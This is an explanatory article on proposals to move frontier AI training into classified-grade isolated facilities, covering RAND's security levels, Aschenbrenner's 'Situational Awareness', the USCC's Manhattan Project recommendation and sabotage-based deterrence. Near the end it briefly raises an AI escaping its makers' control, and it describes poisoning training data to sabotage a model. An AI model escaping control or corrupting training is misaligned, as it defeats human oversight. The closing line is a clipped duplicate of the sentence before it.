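# Proposals to Move Frontier AI Training into Classified-Grade Government Facilities

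## What classified-grade isolation would involve

Frontier training produces the most capable AI models of their time. It consists of long computing runs on very large clusters of specialized chips, and many smaller experiments that researchers use to decide how to set up those runs. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this work in commercial data centers and ordinary offices. Since 2024, several authors and official bodies have argued that the most advanced part of this work should move into facilities isolated to the standard the government uses for its own secrets, because commercial security cannot keep Chinese intelligence services out. Some would put the government in charge. Others would leave the companies in charge and use land, permits or technical standards to press them to protect themselves far better.

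US intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories have run computers in sealed buildings with vetted staff for decades. The proposals borrow from this system, and many of its rules are public.

### What a thief could take

Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organization RAND, attributes the file's value to the chips, data and methods that went into training. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the file could use the model without paying to train it and without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. The thief would need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need to know the architecture, the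 structure the numbers fit into, but might be able to infer it from the file.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models, such as a more efficient architecture or a new way of generating training data, and people carry them in their heads. Situational Awareness, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares them to the strategies of quantitative trading firms, where an hour's talk with a competitor could wipe out the firm's advantage. Aschenbrenner considers them a more urgent problem than stolen models. He argues that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon have been out of date, while the labs were already developing the methods that much stronger systems would depend on.

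Model weights are easier to contain than training methods because they are much larger. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that frontier weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or read them out over the telephone. A defender can therefore slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the building. If the hardware allows only one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file, which is eight trillion bits, would take about 93 days to get out, and someone might notice in that time. A page describing a new training method would get out in a fraction of a second. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

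Protecting algorithmic secrets therefore means controlling people, which is harder the more people need to know them. RAND expected many people to need to know a model's architecture, since researchers improve it and engineers tune it for speed. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. Vetting and monitoring would seem manageable if he is right, but would seem to burden much of the technical staff if RAND is.

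### The parts of isolation

A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, is a room or building accredited for handling the most closely held US intelligence, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The governing directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), allows staff to process, store, use or discuss SCI only inside an accredited SCIF. The heads of intelligence agencies accredit these facilities and can waive parts of the building standard for a documented need. They can delegate both powers, but not to the same official. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for isolation run by the companies themselves, lists what the technical specifications for SCIFs cover: perimeter construction, intrusion detection, access control, soundproofing,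 and protection against faint signals from electronic equipment that a nearby spy can read.

An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to the outside world. CNSS (2015), the official glossary for US national security systems, defines an air gap as a separation between systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. This stops remote hackers working over the internet, but not an infected drive that an employee carries in or a component that someone tampered with at the factory. RAND includes digital access to air-gapped networks among the 38 attack methods it catalogues.

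Staff would need security clearances. A clearance is the government's formal decision that a person may have access to a given type of classified information, made after investigators have looked into matters such as finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. ODNI (2008) sets the policy on who is eligible for SCI. *Situational Awareness* goes well beyond background checks, calling for measures that include regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". That last measure would be a large change in the terms of the job, because researchers in the field change employers often.

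Classified programs divide secret information into compartments, each with its own list of people allowed in, and even the highest clearance does not get someone into a compartment if they are not on its list. In an AI lab, the team preparing training data might know nothing of the method that another team uses to train on it. Compartments limit what one spy can take, but they also stop colleagues from spotting each other's mistakes or combining each other's ideas. RAND's experts disagreed about how tightly to restrict access even to the weights alone. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with authorized access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

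Even on an isolated network, software updates, research papers and training data have to come in, and results have to go out. Incoming files are checked for malicious code and outgoing files for secrets. For years staff did much of this work by hand. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes employees burning CDs to move files between unclassified and classified systems. In June 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks for the US military, announced approval for a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway between its unclassified and classified software development systems. Such gateways save a lot of time, but a network with an automated one no longer meets the CNSS definition of an air gap. "Air-gapped" in a proposal can mean a network that relies on manual transfer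 or one with an automated gateway, and estimates of delay and risk depend on which is meant.

The last part is physical security at the site. Aschenbrenner wants data centers guarded like the most secure military bases, with fortifications, extensive surveillance and an on-site response team. RAND's strictest tier adds supervised access for everyone, routine device inspections, and hardware with most of its communication functions disabled. Governments know how to guard a building this way, but the scale would be unusual. A SCIF can be a single room, while IAPS describes frontier clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

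### One task in an ordinary lab and in an isolated one

An ordinary AI data center has many outside connections. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a typical one into zones for computing, storage, management and access. The access zone links the machines to users and outside networks. The storage zone takes in data from external systems and may share models and their output with outside parties. Paying customers reach the finished model over the internet at all hours, and a company would find this connection the hardest to cut. RAND exempted models in production use from full network isolation even at its strictest level, and called for more research on how to protect them. Aschenbrenner makes no such exception, arguing that the clusters that run a finished model need the same security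 as those that train it.

Some commercial isolation already exists. In *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, Kitson (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's most advanced models now train against a stored copy of the web. This restricts what the models can reach, a much smaller step than sealing off the researchers and their machines.

In an ordinary lab, a researcher who wants to try an open-source library that loads training data faster types one command on her laptop, perhaps at home. A package manager fetches the library and the others it depends on from a public server, usually within a minute or so. She sends the experiment to the cluster, watches its progress in a browser and pastes a graph into the team's chat. If she has the wrong version of the library, she fetches another. She has her answer the same day, but an attacker could get in through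 the open-source library, the laptop or the chat service.

The nearest public model for the isolated version is Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which works on nuclear weapons and runs unclassified and classified supercomputers side by side. To move any file between them, a user first needs an account. On the request form, titled *File Interchange Service (FIS)*, the user provides a clearance level, a program contact and an approved plan. A computer coordinator must then approve the request. LLNL's published user manual describes the rest of the procedure.

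1. She downloads the library and everything it depends on to an unclassified machine at the laboratory. The transfer system refuses connections from off site, even through a virtual private network.
2. She packs the files into a single archive. The system does not accept folders, and it changes hyphens in file names to underscores, which can confuse software that expects the original name.
3. She places the archive in an outgoing folder. A one-way electronic link carries it to the classified side, typically in 10 to 15 minutes. No message tells her that it has arrived.
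4. She logs in on the classified side, collects the archive, installs the library and starts the experiment. If she forgot one dependency, she goes back to the unclassified machine and begins again.

A quarter of an hour is less than one might fear, but an AI facility built to the proposals would add more checks. Aschenbrenner wants several people to sign off before any code runs. Thiergart and colleagues would hold outside data in a separate area for screening and require all code to be tested and signed before it runs near the most sensitive weights.

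Getting a result out takes longer. A researcher needs authorization from her division leader or department head to send files to the unclassified side, and she must renew it every year. The normal route accepts only text files, so a graph has to go through a special process. A derivative classifier, an employee authorized to judge whether material is secret, reviews each file, and the transfer by tape then takes another one to two hours. Colleagues in the same facility with access to the same compartment could see the graph immediately.

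Livermore's practice is only a rough guide to what frontier training would face. AI researchers probably import new software much more often than weapons physicists do, so the import procedure would be more of a nuisance for them. But an isolated lab could keep a screened copy of the popular public software libraries on site, and most imports would then not need to cross the air gap.

### RAND's five security levels

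Most discussion of how much of this apparatus a lab needs uses a scale RAND introduced in 2024. The scale ranks systems by how capable an attacker they can probably withstand, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
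| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider threat program |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
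| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI |

RAND cautiously defined SL5, its highest security level, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart top-priority operations by leading states. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet build such a system and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

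The scale is also narrower than its later use suggests. RAND considered only the theft of weights and deliberately left out the protection of architecture, training data and source code. Many SL5 measures would help protect those too, but a lab could meet the whole benchmark and still lose its best methods when an engineer who remembers them takes another job.

### Proposals and government acts, 2024–2026

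- May 2024: RAND publishes its five security levels.
- June 2024: Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that only a government project can protect the most advanced AI.
- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, calls for a Manhattan Project-style program to build artificial general intelligence.
- January 2025: President Biden orders agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers, with security conditions attached.
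- April 2025: Gladstone AI, a consultancy, publishes its plan for a secured superintelligence project.
- July 2025: The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.
- March 2026: The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, releases version 0.1 of its standard.
- June 2026: Executive Order 14409 creates a classified assessment of frontier models' cyber capabilities, which Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) examines.
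- July 22–23, 2026: NIST holds a workshop on standards for securing AI data centers.
- July 27, 2026: NIST opens Guo and Tomlinson's draft for public comment, until September 25.

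## Aschenbrenner's proposal of June 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. He had worked on the company's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than humans. He says that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that OpenAI considered this a leak (*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, The New Atlantis). He also says that a security memo he had sent to the board came up in the talks about his departure (Dubach 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*).

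Most of the 165-page essay's case for classified-grade isolation is in two chapters, "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Project." The case concerns AI that did not exist when Aschenbrenner wrote the essay. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than any person, by 2030.

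### From superintelligence to a government project

Aschenbrenner starts from the claim that whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate all others militarily. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years is worth. The US-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Superintelligent systems working on weapons might compress decades of progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be worth as much. He thinks the leader could even disable an opponent's nuclear forces, for instance by finding its submarines. He does not estimate how likely any of this is, and he admits that unknown frictions could slow it down. The rest of the argument depends heavily on this premise, because few people would accept constant monitoring of researchers just to protect a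 valuable product.

Aschenbrenner expected China to go after a prize that large, and he thought it could supply the computing power itself. It could already make adequate chips, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has. It lacked the methods, and he expected it to steal them. He estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. He guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs by about the same factor, so a leak of one year's methods would cancel out the controls' effect. A leak of two years' methods would be equivalent to a cluster ten times larger, and four years' methods to one a hundred times larger.

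Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. With many copies of it running, he argued, China could set off its own rapid cycle of AI improving AI and wipe out the American lead. He believed that Chinese leaders had not yet understood this and were holding back their most extreme efforts. Once they understood, he expected them to commit billions of dollars and thousands of staff. As evidence of what spies can do, he listed past operations such as breaking into iPhones with only a phone number and infiltrating an air-gapped atomic weapons program. He also cited the arrest of a man accused of taking AI code from Google.

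Aschenbrenner believes companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage if they adopted the practices of a secretive hedge fund, but he doubts they could resist an all-out state operation. Russian hackers had recently stolen the emails of Microsoft executives, and Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI lab, rated itself 0 on a security scale of 0 to 4.

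Aschenbrenner takes his odds of theft from an unnamed person he describes as a high-level security expert working in the field. This person estimated that even after a private crash program on security, China would still probably be able to steal an AGI system's weights if that were its top priority. Getting the probability down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project".

That is one anonymous opinion, reported second-hand. Aschenbrenner does not say how the estimate was reached or what period it covers, and he describes the risk in the private case only as "likely", so a reader cannot tell whether a government project would cut it from 90 percent or from 55. The estimate also applies only to weights, although he considers methods the more urgent problem. The most pessimistic of the experts RAND interviewed would presumably put the risk at 10 percent or more even for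 a government project.

Aschenbrenner also jumps from arguing for government help to arguing for government control. In some passages he writes that security at this level needs help from the government, or close cooperation with intelligence agencies. In others he writes that security alone is enough to make a government project necessary. To connect the two, he lists what only the state has: the authority to vet employees intensively and threaten them with prison for leaking, the means to guard data centers, and the knowledge of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence. But the government already shares much of this with private defense contractors, so needing it would not by itself require government control.

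### The measures

Aschenbrenner says he has no inside knowledge of classified security and offers his list as a taste of what it would take:

- air-gapped, heavily guarded data centers, both for training models and for inference, which is the running of finished ones
- a SCIF as the workplace of all research staff
- security clearances, extreme vetting, constant monitoring and rigid barriers between teams
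- approval by several people before any code runs
- strict limits on outside software, and compliance with the rules for Top Secret/SCI networks
- hardware that keeps models encrypted while they run, and close scrutiny of every supplier of that hardware
- continual attempts by the NSA or a similar body to break in

He includes inference clusters because they will probably be much larger than the training clusters and their owners will want to run automated researchers on them, so a thief could steal the weights there. This worry is sensible, but he barely discusses the fact that air-gapping every cluster that runs the best models would cut off paying customers. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, the chapter on investment, he expects revenue from AI products to pay for ever larger clusters. The plan seems to work only if Congress pays instead, and he does expect Congress to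 appropriate trillions of dollars.

Aschenbrenner wanted work to begin at once. He thought securing model weights would take years because it would need new hardware and several rounds of trial and error. He argued that methods needed protection immediately. He replied to those who feared delay that a lab working at 90 percent of its speed is better for the country than one whose results China steals.

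### What he concedes

Aschenbrenner holds up private trading firms as a model and grants that they keep their secrets remarkably well. As far as anyone knows, however, they do not have to defend against a state that has made stealing from them its first priority. Their example supports better security at the labs now, which he also wants, but it is weak evidence about whether private labs could withstand an all-out effort by a state.

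Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's security record is imperfect. He lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government among successful acts of espionage. That theft is a problem for his plan, which would put every researcher through the clearance system. He also expects the government to be slow, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up a committee on uranium, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, and the American committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December.

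Aschenbrenner calls the government effort "The Project" and says it need not be literal nationalization. In *Situational Awareness* he imagines something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture of the government, the cloud companies and the AI labs. The labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Companies could develop civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Security is only one of his reasons. He also does not want chief executives to command such a weapon, and he doubts that competing startups would slow down when safety required it.

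Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a forecast. He argues that once officials see what is coming, the government will take over in some form, whether anyone likes it or not. "Some form" is so broad that almost any government involvement could fit the forecast.

### The graphite secret of 1940

Aschenbrenner's main historical example comes from Richard Rhodes's book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The nuclear reactors physicists were planning in 1940 needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. That fall, Fermi measured graphite and found that it looked suitable. The physicist Leo Szilard urged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but eventually agreed.

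In early 1941 Walther Bothe, working in Heidelberg, made the same measurement incorrectly and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. With no published American result to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that, in Aschenbrenner's telling, doomed it. He concludes that one withheld finding can decide a race, and he argues that AI labs were giving away equally important findings at San Francisco parties.

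The story supports secrecy about methods better than it supports a government project. Fermi worked at Columbia University, without an air gap or a guarded site, and withheld his result because a colleague persuaded him to. Germany relied on its own faulty measurement, rather than trying and failing to steal Fermi's. The Germans also decided against a full-scale bomb program in 1942, so the choice of moderator was probably only part of the reason they never built a bomb.

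### The replies

Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts the premises about rapid progress and military importance but denies that a government takeover follows from them. Electricity, steel, explosives and computing are all very important in war, yet governments mostly buy them from private industry. They can do this because they keep only the last few steps secret. For example, anyone may study jet engines, but building a B-2 bomber requires the blueprints. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Tabarrok thinks AI will be more like electricity, a raw input that becomes a weapon only when somebody adds tools, software and secret military data. As evidence, he cites Aschenbrenner's report that GPT-4 could solve about 2 percent of a set of real software problems alone and 14 to 23 percent inside a program built to direct it.

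The strength of this reply depends on how much work remains after the theft. A small team can build that sort of surrounding software in months, while training the model takes a huge cluster. This suggests that the weights are the hard part to reproduce and so the natural thing to guard. A stolen model that could do AI research would need no secret military data. Tabarrok makes a good case against the government running the whole industry, but a much weaker one against locking up the weights.

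Other critics of the nuclear comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such analogies are steering AI policy off course. Dubach adds that a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states can control, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit. This makes a leak harder to contain, but it also makes preventing the first one more important, which is Aschenbrenner's point.

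Kannegieter (2024) disputed Aschenbrenner's date in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in the national security publication Lawfare. He argued that language models could not reason about unfamiliar problems. The best AI score on a set of abstract puzzles was 43 percent, against a human average of 84, and GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers reached five digits. He also expected trouble from a shortage of training data and from models' tendency to invent facts, a problem that Aschenbrenner mentions once in 165 pages.

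Several of these doubts soon became outdated. The next month OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, an ability Aschenbrenner had predicted. When he wrote, the leading model had scored 60 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. By May 2026 the top score Dubach reports was 94.3 percent.

Kannegieter's argument about policy has held up better. He argued that leaders who believe a decisive race will end within three years can justify almost anything, including nationalizing labs and shutting out foreign researchers, and he thought such steps would damage the research they were meant to protect. Another decade would allow time for safety work and diplomacy, and for hardening data centers gradually, which Aschenbrenner himself says is the less painful way.

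Kannegieter also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund on the same thesis. A crash program of data centers would probably have raised the price of many of the things he recommended buying, so he stood to gain if Washington believed him. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, reported that the fund collapsed in July 2026, sold its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel and then returned with a $400 million bet. The losses do not count against the security argument.

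Other critics, from within the AI safety field, argue that the essay helps bring about the race it claims to predict. They draw on securitization theory, from international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a security emergency when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the audience agrees, and that previously unthinkable measures then become acceptable. The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to dangers facing all of humanity, from nuclear weapons to the ozone hole, and found that great powers usually failed to act together when they came to see the issue as a contest for national survival. *Situational Awareness* uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. If China's leaders read that American superintelligence will cancel out their nuclear deterrent, they have a reason to start their own crash program,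 or even to strike first.

Aschenbrenner answers that no treaty would hold, because each side would gain too much by secretly racing ahead. This is also an assertion, and the critics are right that he spends little time on a negotiated pause. Their argument applies more to The Project than to security in general. They accept that tighter protection of weights and better cybersecurity could be useful, and think governments could introduce them through normal politics, without declaring an emergency. Nobody knows how far one essay could push two governments into a race.

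### The forecasts for 2025 to 2028

Aschenbrenner attached dates to his scenario, so much of it can be checked. Construction and spending have followed it fairly closely, as SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicate. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* treats an even faster expansion as realistic. Revenue has lagged behind the scenario, and *How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation written mostly by the AI model Claude, calls this his clearest miss.

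| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A training cluster using 1 gigawatt | About 2026 | Roughly on time: SemiAnalysis calls Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data center |
| $100 billion a year in AI revenue at one big technology company | Mid-2026 | Probably missed: the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion, according to *How did Leopold do* |
| Companies worth $10 trillion | About 2026 | Not by May 2026, when Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion, according to Dubach |
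| $1 trillion a year in AI investment | 2027 | Close: Epoch AI puts capital spending near that level already |
| A training cluster using 10 gigawatts | About 2028 | Open: SpaceX is aiming for 10 gigawatts in 2027, though perhaps not in one cluster |

His political forecasts have been less accurate. He expected Washington to start asking whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, but a congressional commission recommended one in November 2024, as Chessen and Martell (2025) note in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. He expected the project itself to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. By December 2026, with two years left in that window, the labs had not merged, their researchers had not moved to a secure site, and Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars.

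The closest thing to a government takeover was talk of the government taking shares in AI companies. In June 2026, President Trump spoke favorably of making the public a partner in these companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*), and *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the same possibility. A shareholding might give the government money and some influence, but it would not require anyone to work in a SCIF.

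Aschenbrenner wrote that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest. Of his forecasts, this one matters most for isolation and is the hardest to check. Chinese developers have kept up better than he expected they could without stolen secrets. He thought the best American labs would pull far ahead and that openly released models would trail by a couple of years. In *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard written partly with AI, Edison (2026) counts the survival of strong open models as Aschenbrenner's clearest error. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, on a far smaller budget than the leading American labs, released R1, whose reasoning Dubach rates as comparable to o1's.

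Dubach concludes that Aschenbrenner foresaw the spread of methods but misjudged the route, because China caught up by reading published papers and reverse-engineering American models, with DeepSeek as the main example. That may be right, but a researcher who takes a method to a competitor in his head leaves little for the public to find, so the absence of a known theft is only limited evidence that none occurred. The route matters for the proposal because a SCIF can make a method harder to steal but cannot stop a competent rival from working it out.

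## The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project, November 2024

On November 19, 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) published an annual report formally recommending that Congress establish a government program to build AGI. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. The commission gives advice and has no power to spend money or make rules. According to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), it heard 59 expert witnesses that year, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. They chose ten of its 32 recommendations as the most important and put the AGI program first.

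### What the commission asked for

USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of this definition is close to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence, and a system that only matched people would meet the first half but not the second. Officials running the program would need to know which one they were building, if only to tell when they had finished. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on Chinese open models, was still using the definition in March 2026.

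One of the two powers the commission asked for was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, but a company is more likely to build an expensive data center if the government has promised to use it for several years.

The other was a "DX" rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two ratings under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government make suppliers fill rated orders before commercial ones. The commission did not list the items it meant, but chips, electrical transformers and cooling equipment could plausibly qualify. All were already in demand, so the rating could slow down any AI company left out of the program.

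The recommendation named no budget, lead agency, site or deadline. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. But the Army directed the Manhattan Project, and the government owned the main plants that companies such as DuPont ran, so the comparison does not settle who would be in charge of an AGI project.

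Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave a more modest example. In a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, he suggested that a public-private partnership could speed up AI development by making data center permits easier to get.

### The evidence behind it

The recommendation appears in the USCC chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). According to its key findings, the United States led in AI models, total computing power and cloud services, and the United States and like-minded countries led in advanced chips. The chapter cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Three American companies held 67 percent of the world cloud market, while the three largest Chinese companies held about 8 percent.

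The commission also said the Chinese government was spending heavily to catch up. By one estimate, state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014. In 2017 Beijing adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2023 it set a target of raising national computing power by about half within two years.

All this is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence that it had a crash program to build AGI. The chapter's key findings do not mention AGI. The recommendation most needed evidence for the claim Helberg made to Reuters, that "China is racing towards AGI".

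Kuiken argued more from caution than from evidence. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many people when it came out two months after the report. But it was a private company's openly released model, so it is stronger evidence of Chinese engineers' skill than of a secret state project.

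Assuming the worst makes sense when the precaution is cheap. An AGI race would be very expensive, and it might give China a reason to start the program the commission feared.

### Little about security

The recommendation does not mention air gaps, clearances, guarded sites or the protection of model weights. The closest item in the 2024 list is a separate proposal to bar China-based investors from board seats and information rights in strategic technology companies, partly to reduce corporate espionage. The commission knew about the wider problem, as its technology chapter describes years of Chinese efforts to acquire American know-how by legal and illegal means.

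The commission adopted the Manhattan Project's name and its claim on national resources, but not its guarded sites. This is a large gap if Aschenbrenner is right about theft, because a program that sped up the labs without securing them would also speed up China's progress. Even the Manhattan Project's guarded sites were infiltrated by Soviet spies.

### What came of the recommendation

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a law firm that follows trade policy, said that the commission's recommendations are "often not acted upon". In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and administration officials. Axios reported that Congress was mostly busy with budget reconciliation, a procedure for passing tax and spending bills, but that work on specific legislation was expected to pick up.

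The commission did not publicly repeat the call a year later. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) covers quantum computing, biotechnology, robots and chip exports, but no AGI project. Recommendation 8, on competition in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so the commission may have returned to the idea there. The public list does include a government-owned, contractor-run drone factory.

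USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) came out on November 18, by which time Kuiken was the commission's vice chair. According to a Chinese-language news summary, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commission wanted independent security assessments before anyone used Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes such as critical infrastructure. It also wanted companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI project. Based on what is public, the commission's focus seems to have shifted from winning a race to AGI toward controlling trade in chips and models.

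### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, made the best-known strategic objection to such a project. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They take the military importance of superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, but they expect China to do the same.

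Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a Manhattan Project for AI rests on the mistaken assumption that rivals would not try to stop it. If the United States were about to build a system that would let it dominate every rival, China would face two bad outcomes. The project might succeed, leaving China at America's mercy, or the Americans might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. China would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished.

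They also think China would have the means. It could first spy on the project to learn what to attack. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt training data or degrade a training run, so that the finished model performed poorly and nobody knew why. If this failed, China could openly launch cyberattacks to disable cooling systems or nearby power plants. They doubt that missiles, the last resort, would be needed.

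Such a project would be hard to hide because a large cluster needs enormous amounts of power and cooling, and satellites can see it being built. According to the paper, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take several times as long and cost far more, and replacing its chips later would be very difficult.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. They believe this already describes relations between the AI powers.

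The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but no obvious line separates an ordinary commercial training run from a bid for dominance. Each side would have to decide how much progress was too much, and might guess wrong. A government also has to believe that its sabotage would work. If China thought it could delay an American project by only a few months, its threat would deter less and it would be more tempted to use greater force.

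### Why a race might defeat itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, which appeared the winter after the commission's report. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

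- A rational rival that expects to lose decisively has a reason to attack first, so the race raises the risk of war.
- An AI powerful enough to defeat a major military might also be powerful enough to escape its makers' control, and a race leaves less time to prevent that.
- Whoever controlled such a system could use it at home, against the courts, Congress and voters who are supposed to restrain them.

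Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, whereas advocates of racing usually picture a prisoner's dilemma. Scores from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) illustrate the difference.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the other races | 1 | 1 |

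In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is always better. Racing scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. In the trust dilemma, the better choice depends on *p*, the probability that the rival will hold back. Holding back scores 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one half.

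The threshold depends on how bad a race would be. If a race between the two countries were as bad as losing, it would score 1 instead of 2, and holding back would be better whenever there was any chance that the rival would do the same. Someone who thinks control of superintelligence is a solved or minor problem might rank winning alone above mutual restraint, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. The two assumptions therefore make racing self-defeating only if there is also a substantial chance of war, loss of control or tyranny. These chances are hard to estimate, but few people who expect superintelligence soon would put all three near zero.

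t is hard to put a number on any of these, but few people who expect superintelligence soon would put all three near zero.

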